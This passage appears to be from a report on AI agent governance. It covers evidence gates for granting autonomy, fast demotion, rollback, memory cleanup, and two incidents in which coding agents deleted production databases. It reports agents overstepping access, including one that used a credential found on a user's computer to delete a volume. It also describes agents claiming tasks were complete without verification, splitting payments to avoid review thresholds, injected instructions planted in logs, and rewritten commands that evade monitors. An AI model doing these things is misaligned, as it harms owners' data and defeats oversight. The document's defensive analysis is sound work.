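Independent evidence is consistent with this. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality and can't rule out that the agents improved.

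In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent's work depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time available and the possible consequences. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. If the shop's employees have approved 500 refunds in a row, that is weak evidence that the refunds were right. Somebody should check a sample against the order records before the owner stops requiring approval.

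Many users have little choice about how an agent's actions are approved. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the main alternative to constant permission requests was an AI guardrail, which users can't always control.

### Autonomy grows with experience

An agent's autonomy can increase without a formal decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although a typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds.

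Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for a programmer at a screen, but stepping in is too late once a bank has paid a refund. Some of the growth may also occur because people who were comfortable with autonomy from the start are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

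In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and the sample covers only one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. A team that tested its agent with approvals on should check from time to time which setting people use.

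### Choosing among 180 configurations

A team comparing three models, three harnesses, five sets of tools and four autonomy levels has 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 180 configurations, before it varies the permissions. Running 100 tasks ten times on each would take 180,000 runs. *AgentAssay* gives a cost of $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, so the total would be between $900,000 and $2.7 million.

The team can start by removing every configuration it would never use. It then ranks the rest by the worst harm the agent could cause in each, which doesn't require running the agent. A configuration that lets the agent send money or delete records without approval goes at the top, and one that only lets it draft replies goes at the bottom. The team runs the full set of tests on the configurations at the top.

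Choosing configurations by harm ranking alone would miss bad combinations further down the list. The earlier comparisons showed that harnesses and models interact, and tools and approval rules can too. Programmers often use pairwise testing for this, choosing configurations so that every pair of options appears together at least once. Here 20 configurations are enough, and fewer would not work because five tool sets and four autonomy levels already make 20 pairs.

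The team might run 50 tasks once on each of those 20 configurations, then 100 tasks ten times on each of the six most dangerous. That is 7,000 runs, which would cost $35,000 to $105,000. The first stage reliably finds only frequent problems, since a harmful action that occurs in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of never appearing in 50 runs. Pairwise testing can also miss a failure that needs three particular options at once. If the team already suspects such a combination, such as an agent that can read private files and send email with no approvals required, it should add that configuration by hand.

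Replay can reduce the number of runs further. If the model doesn't know which approval rule applies, the team can record its requests once and work out which ones each of the four rules would have allowed. That leaves 45 combinations of model, harness and tools to run. The calculation holds only until a reviewer refuses a request, because the model then sees a different reply and may act differently.

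A team that changes an agent already in use can start from the part that changed.

| Change | Tests to run | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| New model | All ordinary tasks and attacks, on the old and new versions | Tasks that got worse, new habits, attack success rate |
| New harness | The same tasks and attacks in both harnesses, and on the bare model | Harmful actions on tasks the agent can do |
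| New tool or data | Hijacking tests on the whole agent, with attacks that adapt | What the new tool makes possible together with the old ones |
| Fewer approvals | Planted mistakes with real reviewers; recorded requests under the new rule | Mistakes that now take effect, and staff time saved |
| Wider permissions | Forbidden requests sent with the agent's own credentials; out-of-scope tests with the new access | Worst reachable harm, and attempts to use the new access |
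| New instructions | All ordinary tasks; out-of-scope tests with and without written limits | Task success and out-of-scope actions |

The shop's owner wants to make two of these changes at once, the new approval rule and the new limit. Testing them separately would miss the main risk of combining them. If the software applies the $50 threshold to each payment, the agent could split a $500 refund into eleven payments of about $45, and no employee would see any of them. As with a new model and harness, the shop should test all four combinations of the old and new rule and limit, and include a customer who asks for the money in instalments.

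## How much evidence should it take to widen or narrow an agent's freedom?

Suppose the shop's owner now has the test results for unreviewed refunds. The agent handled 300 ordinary requests without a mistake, the employees are tired of approving refunds, and the busy season starts in three weeks. Under that pressure almost any result looks good enough, so the owner should have set the passing standard before the tests began.

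A gate records that decision. It names the freedom on offer, the tests the agent has to pass, the thresholds, the date on which the approval runs out and the person who authorises the change. One for the shop might look like this:

| Part of the gate | The shop's rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may refund up to $50 in total per order without approval, in one named configuration |
| Required tests | 1,500 ordinary requests, 300 fraudulent ones, and 50 attempts to get round the limit with instalments |
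| Threshold | No wrong payment in any of them |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or as soon as the model, harness, tools or permissions change |
| Authoriser | The finance manager, who isn't responsible for the launch date |

The figure of 1,500 comes from what a wrong refund costs and how often the shop can afford one. The gate needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes because customers and fraudsters change their habits even when the agent stays the same. When the approval expires, employees handle refunds again until someone renews it, so the agent doesn't keep its freedom just because people forgot to check.

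### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails each task independently with probability p, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does complete all n, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%. For n above about 30, that rate is close to 3/n.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be | Possible failures in 10,000 tasks |
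|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Even after the owner's 300 clean runs, the agent could therefore still issue as many as about 100 wrong refunds in the next 10,000 runs. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) criticise the common rule that an agent earns a freedom after ten clean approvals. They calculate that an operator's own stated risk tolerance requires 3 to 15 times as much evidence. Their company makes software that decides which of an agent's actions need approval, and they acknowledge that its default is still ten clean approvals.

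A rule that allows no failures will also reject some good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. The shop can plan for this by running a longer test that allows one or two failures. To conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, it needs 473 runs if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. It has to choose among these plans before it sees any results.

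These bounds assume independent runs. If the 300 runs are 30 requests tried ten times each, and the agent always treats the same request the same way, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%.

### Severity and reversibility

The tolerable failure rate depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the shop can accept losing $100 a month on each type of action, and the agent performs each type 1,000 times a month. That allows an average loss of $0.10 per action, so the tolerable failure rate is $0.10 divided by the loss per failure.

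| Action | Loss per failure | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer where a parcel is | $2 | 5% | 60 |
| Refund up to $50 | $50 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Refund up to $500 | $500 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Change the account that receives refunds | $5,000 | 0.002% | 150,000 |

At 1,000 tasks a month, collecting the evidence would take 15 months for $500 refunds and more than twelve years for account changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that rare, severe failures may need more observations than a deployment can plausibly accumulate. It is sensible to keep a person in charge of such actions. For example, Taneja and Weber's software sorts actions into 33 types, and 13 of them, including reading credentials and deploying software, always need approval, however long the clean record is.

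Widening an agent's freedom takes less evidence when its mistakes can be reversed. If the shop holds each payment for a day and an audit recovers 80% of the wrong ones, a wrong $500 refund costs $100 on average, so 3,000 clean runs are enough instead of 15,000. The shop should test the recovery before relying on it, because the effects of some actions can't be undone.

The kind of harm also depends on the agent's autonomy. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), the main risk from an agent that only advises is that it wastes time or misleads people, while an agent that acts can make unsafe changes that are hard to audit. An error rate that was tolerable for an adviser may therefore be far too high once the agent can carry out its own advice.

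Even at $5 per run, the low end of the *AgentAssay* estimate, 1,500 test runs cost $7,500, more than six years of the losses the shop has agreed to accept on small refunds. The shop's own agent may be much cheaper to run, but its supervised work provides even cheaper evidence because employees already check every refund.

But approvals are weaker evidence than tests, because reviewers miss things. At the catch rates of about 60% and 14% found in the experiments described earlier, 300 approvals without a correction could hide true failure rates as high as about 1.7% and 7%, respectively. The shop should therefore check a random sample of the approved cases against the order records.

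The count must also include the requests that employees refused. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a record of completed actions omits the proposals reviewers rejected, which makes the agent look better than it is. An approval that somebody later had to reverse shouldn't count as a success. If employees approve more requests unchanged while reversals also rise, that is a reason not to give the agent more freedom.

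### Testing until the agent passes

Suppose an agent fails its gate because of one wrong payment, and the team reruns the test a week later. Each retry gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent that fails 1% of its tasks has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 clean runs. Over ten attempts, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, and anyone who sees only the final result will think the evidence is strong.

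Rules that count successes in a row have this flaw built in. In Taneja and Weber's software, a rejection resets the count to zero and the agent starts again. Even if the reviewer catches every mistake, an agent that gets one task in ten wrong will reach ten correct ones in a row after about 19 tasks on average. Requiring 300 in a row only delays the problem. An agent with a 1% failure rate will reach 300 after about 1,900 tasks on average, or two months of work at the shop.

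The remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and make each one harder to pass. If the shop allows ten attempts and wants an overall error risk of 5%, each attempt gets 0.5%, which takes about 530 clean runs instead of 300. The sequential test described earlier also lets the shop look at results early without raising the error risk above the chosen level, as long as the boundaries are fixed beforehand.

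A team that repairs the agent between attempts has a better reason to test again. But the repaired agent is a new configuration, so its count of successes restarts at zero.

### Four proposals

Four proposals from 2026 turn evidence of this kind into rules for raising and lowering an agent's autonomy.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set a separate level for each of the agent's skills. The agent begins by observing. It then drafts in a sandbox, next produces work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The step from observing to drafting needs only a person's authorisation. After that, the agent rises one level under this rule:

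Graduate(Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁) ⇔ (C1 ∧ C2) ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

Lᵢ is the current level and Lᵢ₊₁ the next one. The sign ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Here are the other symbols, with invented figures for the shop:

| Symbol | Meaning | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | People corrected a smaller share of the latest batch than of the batch three earlier | 2 of 100, down from 8 of 100 |
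| C2 | That share is no higher than a fixed limit, τ_corr | 2%, with a limit of 3% |
| SCORER | The organisation has a validated automatic scorer of quality | Yes |
| Q1 | At least a share p of the batch scores τ or higher | 97 of 100, with p set at 95% |
| H_auth | 1 if a person has recorded an authorisation, otherwise 0 | 1 once the finance manager signs |

The refund agent qualifies, but two corrections in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 6%, twice the limit, so a costly action would require much larger batches. If the shop had no scorer, the rule would skip Q1. C1 blocks the promotion of an agent that needed no corrections three batches ago, because the agent can't improve on zero. An agent that isn't changing has a roughly even chance of passing C1. Because the batches don't overlap, nobody can count the same good results twice, but the rule doesn't limit the number of attempts.

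Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting mistakes. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had an AI model score answer quality. The pilot didn't test whether the promotion rule identifies agents that deserve more freedom.

That rule applies when somebody proposes a higher level, but an agent can gain freedom in less obvious ways. Suppose the shop lowers the refund limit from $100 to $80 and, in the same update, lets the agent issue store credit. The update looks like a restriction, yet the agent can now do something it couldn't do before. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, which Mehdi Shajari published in November 2026, covers this case with the following condition, slightly simplified here:

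Q(A_new) \ Q(A_old) ≠ ∅ ⇒ Promote(E*, C, X)

Q(A) is the set of requests that a grant of authority A allows. The left side means that the new grant allows at least one consequential request that the old one did not. If so, the change must pass the organisation's promotion test, which uses the eligible evidence E*, the claims C that this evidence supports, and the current conditions X. A change that only removes freedom needs no such evidence. Other rules may still block a change that passes the test, and the owner's ceiling always applies.

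To count, evidence must be both valid and applicable. A test of last month's harness may still be valid, meaning genuine and unexpired, but it doesn't apply if the harness has changed since. In one of Shajari's simulations, a trading agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market moved outside the conditions covered by the agent's tests, the system limited the agent to proposing simulated orders of up to $1,000. It restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal.

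In another simulation, two organisations had the same evidence after the same change. The one with a cautious policy ended live trading, while the one with a more tolerant policy allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Even perfect evidence doesn't determine how much freedom to grant, because somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept. The simulations covered how an agent loses and regains authority, but not the promotion rule.

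Zhang and Zhang also set a fixed limit on the freedom an agent can earn. Only a new grant from the user can raise that limit, however good the agent's track record. They add that an evidence gate can't serve as a security control if the agent can manufacture the evidence. The refund agent should therefore not be able to edit the log used to count its mistakes.

In network operations, it is useful to set an agent's freedom separately for each type of incident. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults at a large cloud provider. At level 0, the agent suggests a repair and a person carries it out. At level 1, a person approves each repair before the agent makes it. At level 2, a person reviews the repair afterwards. At level 3, the agent works alone on approved types of incident, and at level 4 it can also revise its own procedures.

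An agent moves up a level when it stays within set thresholds for a minimum period on five measures: success rate, time to resolution, unnecessary or wrong actions, rollbacks and human overrides. If it fails too often on one type of incident, the system lowers its level for that type only. For example, an agent that restarts failed switches well but mishandles routing would keep its level for restarts and move down for routing. If failures rise sharply across all incident types, the whole system can return to giving advice. Level 4 is hard to reconcile with this approach because once an agent rewrites its procedures, the results that earned its promotion came from a somewhat different agent.

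Malik, who works on networking at Microsoft Azure, reports that the agents resolved over 90% of well-understood faults and took needless action in fewer than 5% of cases, with no effect visible to customers. Of the four proposals, only this one reports results from live operations. Malik doesn't give the number of incidents, the threshold values or the number of demotions, so readers can't tell how strongly the record supports the agents' safety. As the table of clean runs shows, 300 repairs without harm are much weaker evidence of safety than 30,000.

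In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) discuss what evidence a gate should accept when a coding agent reports that a job is done. They count the work as verified only if a check ran after the last edit, since an earlier check covers a version that no longer exists. In 45 sessions of one developer's work with a coding agent, an estimated 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without such a check (95% interval: 17% to 36%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the agent marking them complete.

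Their levels run from L0, where the agent only proposes code, to L4, where it merges and deploys code unattended. At L2, the agent may hand back work without approval at each step, as long as every claim is verified or clearly flagged as unverified. For L3, where several agents build on one another's work, they suggest that at least 95% of claimed completions should be verified. In their data, 42.2% were. L4 also requires a signed record of where each file came from, and the agent must automatically lose that level if results get worse.

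The gap between 42% and 95% suggests that a gate shouldn't rely on an agent's own reports, though we can't tell from one developer's habits how large the gap is elsewhere. The prototype also records only that a check ran, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and K S list fixing this as their first improvement. They have not tried out the gates.

| Proposal | Unit of freedom | Needed to rise | Causes a fall | Data |
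|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Skill | Few and falling corrections, and a person's authorisation | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar inputs | Small pilot of answer quality |
| Shajari | Actions, amounts and conditions | Eligible evidence for any newly allowed request | Evidence that no longer applies | Simulated falls and recoveries |
| Malik | Type of incident | Sustained results on five measures | Failures of one type, or overall | Live results without counts |
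| Khan and K S | Class of coding task | Verified claims of completion | A measure past its threshold | 45 sessions, gates untested |

### Why agents fall faster than they rise

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, makes promotion slow and demotion fast to counteract the habit of delegating too early. An agent drops a level immediately after a critical error, after two consecutive review cycles with too many errors, or when the team can no longer check its work properly. Any team member can trigger the drop without formal approval.

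One reason for this asymmetry is that demoting a good agent by mistake does less harm than leaving a bad one in place. The first mistake means employees spend some extra hours approving refunds, while the second loses the shop money on every wrong payment.

A failure also carries more information than a success. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent fails once in 1,000 tasks or once in 20. A success is almost equally likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence. A failure is 50 times as likely in the worse case, so it takes about 78 successes to offset one failure.

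A demotion has to apply to actions the agent has approved but not yet carried out. If an agent approves a refund at noon and loses the authority to do so at 12:05, the payment may still be in a queue. Shajari's system gives each grant of authority a version number and checks that number again just before the action. In a simulation, it rejected an order approved under the old version before the order reached the broker.

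Fast demotion can make an agent switch repeatedly between more and less freedom. Suppose the shop demotes the agent in any week when more than 2% of 200 refunds are wrong, and promotes it again when the rate is 2% or less. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would exceed that limit by chance in about 37% of weeks. Raising the demotion limit to 4% while keeping the promotion limit lower cuts these false alarms to about 2% of weeks, but it also slows detection of a real decline. If the agent's true error rate doubled to 4%, it would exceed the new limit in only about 40% of weeks.

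A waiting period also helps. After a demotion, the agent might stay at the lower level for 30 days and then need new evidence, gathered after the repair, to move back up. Employees review its work again during that time, so its mistakes do less harm. The delay should apply only to promotion. A serious error, such as sending one customer's data to another, should lower the agent's level at once, even if its average is good.

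Attackers can exploit automatic demotion. A competitor could flood the shop with false complaints so that the agent loses its freedom during the busy season. Shajari suggests acting at once on a confirmed breach but looking for a second source before acting on ambiguous signs. Nobody has tested how well this works against a real attacker. The shop also needs enough employees to take over the agent's work, or a demotion will leave customers waiting.

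### Does routine success say anything about rare disasters?

The main objection to earned freedom is that an agent builds its record on easy tasks. Out of 3,000 refunds, perhaps three involve a thief using a stolen account. If the agent handles all three correctly, its overall record looks excellent, but its failure rate on stolen accounts could still be as high as 63%. Handling more routine refunds would barely lower that figure.

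Testers can partly answer the objection by creating the rare cases on purpose. If the agent handles 300 varied stolen-account requests in the sandbox without a failure, the bound on its failure rate for that kind of request falls to 1%. How reliable the bound is depends on how closely the test requests resemble real ones, and it doesn't cover a fraud that nobody thought of. Shajari similarly argues that a trading agent's success with simulated money doesn't show how it handles real losses, partly completed orders or a broker whose system fails.

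Value limits are a stronger answer because they still work when testing has missed a problem. If the payment service allows unreviewed refunds of at most $50 per order and $1,000 per day, and somebody checks the account every evening, the shop can't lose more than $1,000 before a person looks, whether the agent fails on 1% of stolen accounts or on all of them. The shop can then raise the daily limit in steps, as results come in at each step.

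Granting freedom separately for each type of task stops an agent from earning freedom on hard tasks by succeeding at easy ones. The policy in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* does this by not counting success with one type of action towards freedom with another. This works only if the software sorts actions correctly. Taneja and Weber used eight techniques to rewrite risky commands without changing their effect, and their software recognised 52% of the rewritten commands on average. It recognised none of the three cases that split "download this program and run it" into separate steps. The refund agent could similarly split a refund into instalments, which is why the shop's gate limits the total per order.

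These replies make the objection manageable for refunds, where the shop can cap the loss. They are much weaker when a single action could cause enormous harm, such as deleting the only copy of the order database. No realistic number of clean runs would justify letting the agent do that without approval, so the approval requirement should stay.

### Gates under commercial pressure

A gate also has to withstand pressure from people who want the agent approved. Reviewing takes time, the launch date is fixed, and the team that built the agent often runs the tests too. Managers can lower a threshold after seeing the score, or leave an "interim" approval in place for a year.

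Figures on how often approvals become a formality are hard to find, but there is evidence of pressure on reviewers. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report on more than 10,000 developers, in which adopting AI tools was associated with 98% more merged code changes, 91% more time spent on reviews and 9% more defects per developer. It also cites research in which most changes written by agents waited a long time for review or never got one. These figures are second-hand, and they don't show that AI caused the differences. Still, a company whose agents produce twice as much work with the same reviewers has to slow down, hire more reviewers, or let approvals become a formality.

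Stricter gates aren't always better. Taneja and Weber argue that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every consequential action, and are then less protected than if they had never installed it. If a gate stops requiring approval for parcel updates after 60 clean runs, the employees have more time to review the $500 refunds.

The other protections are organisational. *HAIF* treats a lack of reviewing capacity as a reason to demote the agent to a lower level of freedom. The shop can have someone outside the project sign the gate, and have the payment service withdraw the agent's freedom automatically when the approval expires. If the owner goes ahead despite a failed test, the gate can require a written note of which threshold the agent missed, a lower daily limit and an approval that lasts one week.

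## What does rolling back an agent restore?

An agent can pass its gate and still make mistakes later. Suppose the shop moves its refund agent to a new model on Monday. On Tuesday a customer wrongly writes that the shop always refunds late orders in full. The shop refunds only the delivery fee, but the agent stores the customer's claim in its memory as a rule. By Friday it has overpaid 40 customers by about $30 each, or about $1,200 in all, and told each of them that this is the shop's policy. Every refund was under $50, so no employee saw any of them.

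The owner blames the new model and switches back to the old one. But the old model reads the same rule from memory and keeps paying.

People use "rollback" to mean three different things. The first is restoring the software to an earlier configuration so that the agent behaves as it used to. The second is withdrawing authority, which limits what the agent can do from now on, however it behaves. The third is repairing the effects, in this case the 40 payments and 40 messages, which no change to the agent will undo. The owner restored one part of the software but did not withdraw any authority or repair the effects.

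### What the shop has to save

The shop can only go back to versions it has kept, and it needs to keep more than the model's name.

| Part | What to save | What can happen if the rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | The new model's habits remain |
| Instructions | Full text, and the harness version that used it | The old model gets instructions written for the new one |
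| Tool definitions | Descriptions, input formats and code versions | The old instructions refer to a tool that now works differently |
| Memory | Dated copies of all notes | The false rule stays |
| Permissions | Access lists and spending limits, but not the secret keys | The agent can do more than it could when it was last tested |
| Policies | Approval rules and the shop's own refund rules | The agent and the employees follow different rules |

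Saving the instructions is useful only if the agent is running the saved text. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes hashing each version of the instructions, checking the running text against that hash every time somebody uses the agent, and suspending the agent if the two don't match.

If each of these six parts has an old and a new version, there are 64 possible combinations. The shop has probably tested only two of them, all old and all new. Suppose it had shortened the instructions on Monday, dropping the line about checking identities because the new model checked them anyway. If the owner then restored only the old model, the agent might pay impostors, even though both the old and the new configuration had passed the test for this.

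### Parts that never ran together

The same problem can arise in the middle of a job. Many harnesses save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state that it can return to after a failure. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that removes malicious code, scans the cleaned files and records that the scan passed. If a rollback restores the files from before the clean-up but keeps the scan record for the cleaned files, the agent may release the malicious code as verified.

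Their study covers three kinds of checkpoint:

| What the checkpoint saves | Systems tested | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own records, such as the conversation and finished steps | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files and running programs |
| Files in the project folder | Hermes, Cline | Running programs and files elsewhere |
| The whole sandbox, including running programs | E2B | Harness records kept outside the sandbox |

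Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks in each of the five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run and checked what came back. In 67.2% of the 1,735 runs, some state that the task depended on inside the system did not match the checkpoint. In 28.2%, the restored parts contradicted one another. These contradictions occurred only in Hermes and Cline, which can restore files and conversation to different points in time. E2B had neither problem.

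The percentages cover faults that could change a task's outcome, so they don't measure actual harm. But when the researchers built attacks around 30 of the faults, all 30 worked. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a natural remedy, restoring the agent's context and environment together while keeping a record of the earlier attempt.

Restoring a checkpoint does not undo an agent's actions in the outside world. If the agent sends a refund and the harness crashes before recording it, the refund looks unpaid after the rollback and the agent pays again. If the harness records the refund first and crashes before the agent sends it, the customer never gets the money. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and other outside actions, and made each fail between the action and the record. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 of them, and recording first in 93. They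 placed the failure at the worst possible moment, so ordinary crashes would cause these errors far less often. A shop can prevent double payment by giving each refund a permanent number and having the payment service reject a second payment with the same number.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

On Friday, the shop first has to stop the agent. It should do this in the harness and the payment service, because a message telling the agent to stop works only if the model follows it. The shop also has to cancel any refunds waiting in the queue, and employees take over the complaints.

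Next, the shop revokes the agent's credentials. Stopping the harness doesn't cancel the agent's key to the payment service, and a log or an attacker may have a copy of that key. The shop should check with each service which keys are active, since the agent's own records may be incomplete. In another example from Wu and colleagues, an agent obtains a new key and fails before recording it. After the rollback it requests another, and the first key stays active but untracked.

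Before anyone cleans up, the shop copies the memory, logs, settings and payment records to a place the agent can't change. The copy shows which complaint the false rule came from and which refunds followed it. The copy is more reliable if the agent never had write access to its logs, a restriction the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend.

### Cleaning the memory

The shop could delete the false rule or restore the agent's whole memory to its state on Monday. Deleting only the rule keeps everything else the agent has learned since then, but it may miss copies. The agent has probably written "late delivery, refunded in full" in the notes of 40 customers, and a model that reads enough of those notes could infer the rule again.

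Restoring the whole memory removes the copies too. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the entire memory at every change. With it, the shop could return to the moment before Tuesday's complaint, but it would also lose every correct note made since then, such as a customer's new address. It is probably safest to restore the old snapshot and let an employee add back the notes worth keeping. Some notes that were true when written will be out of date by then, so *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates notes about the state of an abandoned attempt, which should revert with the checkpoint, from general lessons, which can stay.

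An agent asked to clean its own memory may encounter the attacker's instructions while doing so. Bai and colleagues tested this kind of job in 21 of *HarnessRisk*'s 128 cases. In each, the agent has to investigate and then repair a contaminated system, for example by revoking access or restoring an earlier state. The attacker's instruction is typically in material an investigator would read, such as a log or a recovery record. The design allows for 882 recovery runs across all configurations.

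Bai and colleagues report that agents frequently identified the contamination but kept the unsafe token, extension, policy or memory. Some agents wrote a report on the evidence without finishing the repair. These findings come from reading representative runs, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. In the rest of the benchmark, too, agents that noticed a danger didn't reliably act on it.

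An agent can also resist an attack and still keep the attacker's material. GLM-5.2 did what the attacker wanted far less often in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, but the attack left lasting changes, such as to memory or settings, in about the same share of runs (18.8% and 18.0%). The benchmark's AI judge agreed with human reviewers about lasting changes in 84.3% of a sample.

A person or an ordinary program should therefore remove the false rule and then search the stored memory for copies, rather than rely on the agent's statement that it has deleted the rule.

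### Restoring, repairing and retesting

The shop now restores last week's model, instructions and tool definitions together. Restoring last week's exact permissions could be a mistake, though. If the shop withdrew the agent's access to a customer database on Wednesday, the old settings would restore that access. The agent should get the narrower of the old and current permissions. If the shop really changed its refund policy that week, the old instructions also need to be updated with the new policy.

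Repairing the effects takes longer. Restoring Monday's order database would erase the week's genuine orders, so employees have to correct the 40 records one by one, using the payment service's list. The shop can ask customers to return the money, or decide that $30 each isn't worth the ill will. It can't unsend the 40 messages, but it can send corrections. Some harm can't be repaired. If the agent had sent one customer's address to another, the shop could only tell the person affected.

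Finally, the shop retests the agent, because this combination of an old model, a cleaned memory and narrower permissions is new, even if each part has passed a test before. The tests should repeat the incident, with one customer making the same false claim and another later complaining about a late order. Employees approve every refund until the agent again meets the evidence threshold in its gate.

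### Should every model change suspend an agent?

In the example, the shop chose to change the model. If the supplier changes it instead, a financial institution following Narayanan and Nagaraj's July 2026 proposal would suspend the agent immediately. The institution would also discard the baseline it uses to monitor the agent, which is an average of the agent's written reasoning in earlier tests. The agent could return only after it passed its full set of tests and got a new baseline. The institution could not make exceptions for agents in the top two of three risk tiers.

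A baseline takes at least 500 test runs for an agent in the riskiest tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest, and people have to review at least a tenth of them. The example organisation in *Recursive Governance* has four agents in the riskiest tier, six in the middle and seven in the lowest. If all 17 use the same model, one update to that model requires at least 3,550 runs and 355 human reviews. At *AgentAssay*'s $5 to $15 per run, the runs would cost about $18,000 to $53,000. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 59 hours.

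If a supplier updated its model every month, the cost would rise to between $213,000 and $639,000 a year, plus about 710 hours of reviewing. The riskiest agents also need attack tests. Each update would stop all 17 agents on the same day, and if retesting took three days, they would be out of service for 36 days a year. A bank might accept that for an agent that trades shares, but few organisations would accept it for one that drafts replies.

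Version pinning avoids most of this disruption, because the agent can keep working during the tests. With pinning, immediate suspension makes sense mainly when a supplier changes the model behind a high-risk agent without warning. The rule works only if somebody notices the change, and faults like those at Anthropic in August 2025 don't show up as a new version.

Taken literally, the rule would also hinder a rollback, because going back to last month's model is another version change and the old baseline is gone. The shop should keep each baseline with the configuration it belongs to. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework in a simulation with artificial data and no real language model, and they didn't measure how well suspension works or what it costs.

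### When the old version is gone

A rollback plan can stop working while nobody is using it. Suppliers retire old models, so the shop's saved settings may name a model it can no longer run. Even a hosted model that is still available may behave differently by the time the shop rolls back, as Bai and colleagues warn. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) can keep its own copy and the software needed to run it.

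For a hosted model, the shop should choose and test another fallback before the provider retires the model. It also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on any model, such as employees who can look up orders and pay refunds themselves. If nobody has done that job for a year, the employees' accounts may have expired, or there may be too few employees to do it.

### Two deleted databases

First-hand accounts of two incidents in 2026 show how much recovery can depend on luck. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes losing the live systems of an online course platform on 26 February. He was using Claude Code to set up another website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates.

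While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old file across, and the agent started using it without his noticing. The agent then told Terraform to destroy everything on the list. That command was meant for the duplicates, but restoring the old file had made it apply to the real platform.

The command deleted two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He had never fully tested his own recovery process. Now he keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program builds a new database from a backup and checks that the database is readable. He also runs all destructive commands himself.

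Two months later, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company that mainly serves car rental firms. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the deletion took about nine seconds. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the agent had found a key on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately.

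Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software. Other customers couldn't count on recovery. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that such deletions were immediate and permanent. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway explained that it had a snapshot for PocketOS because the agent had deleted a whole volume, which was very different from deleting data inside a database.

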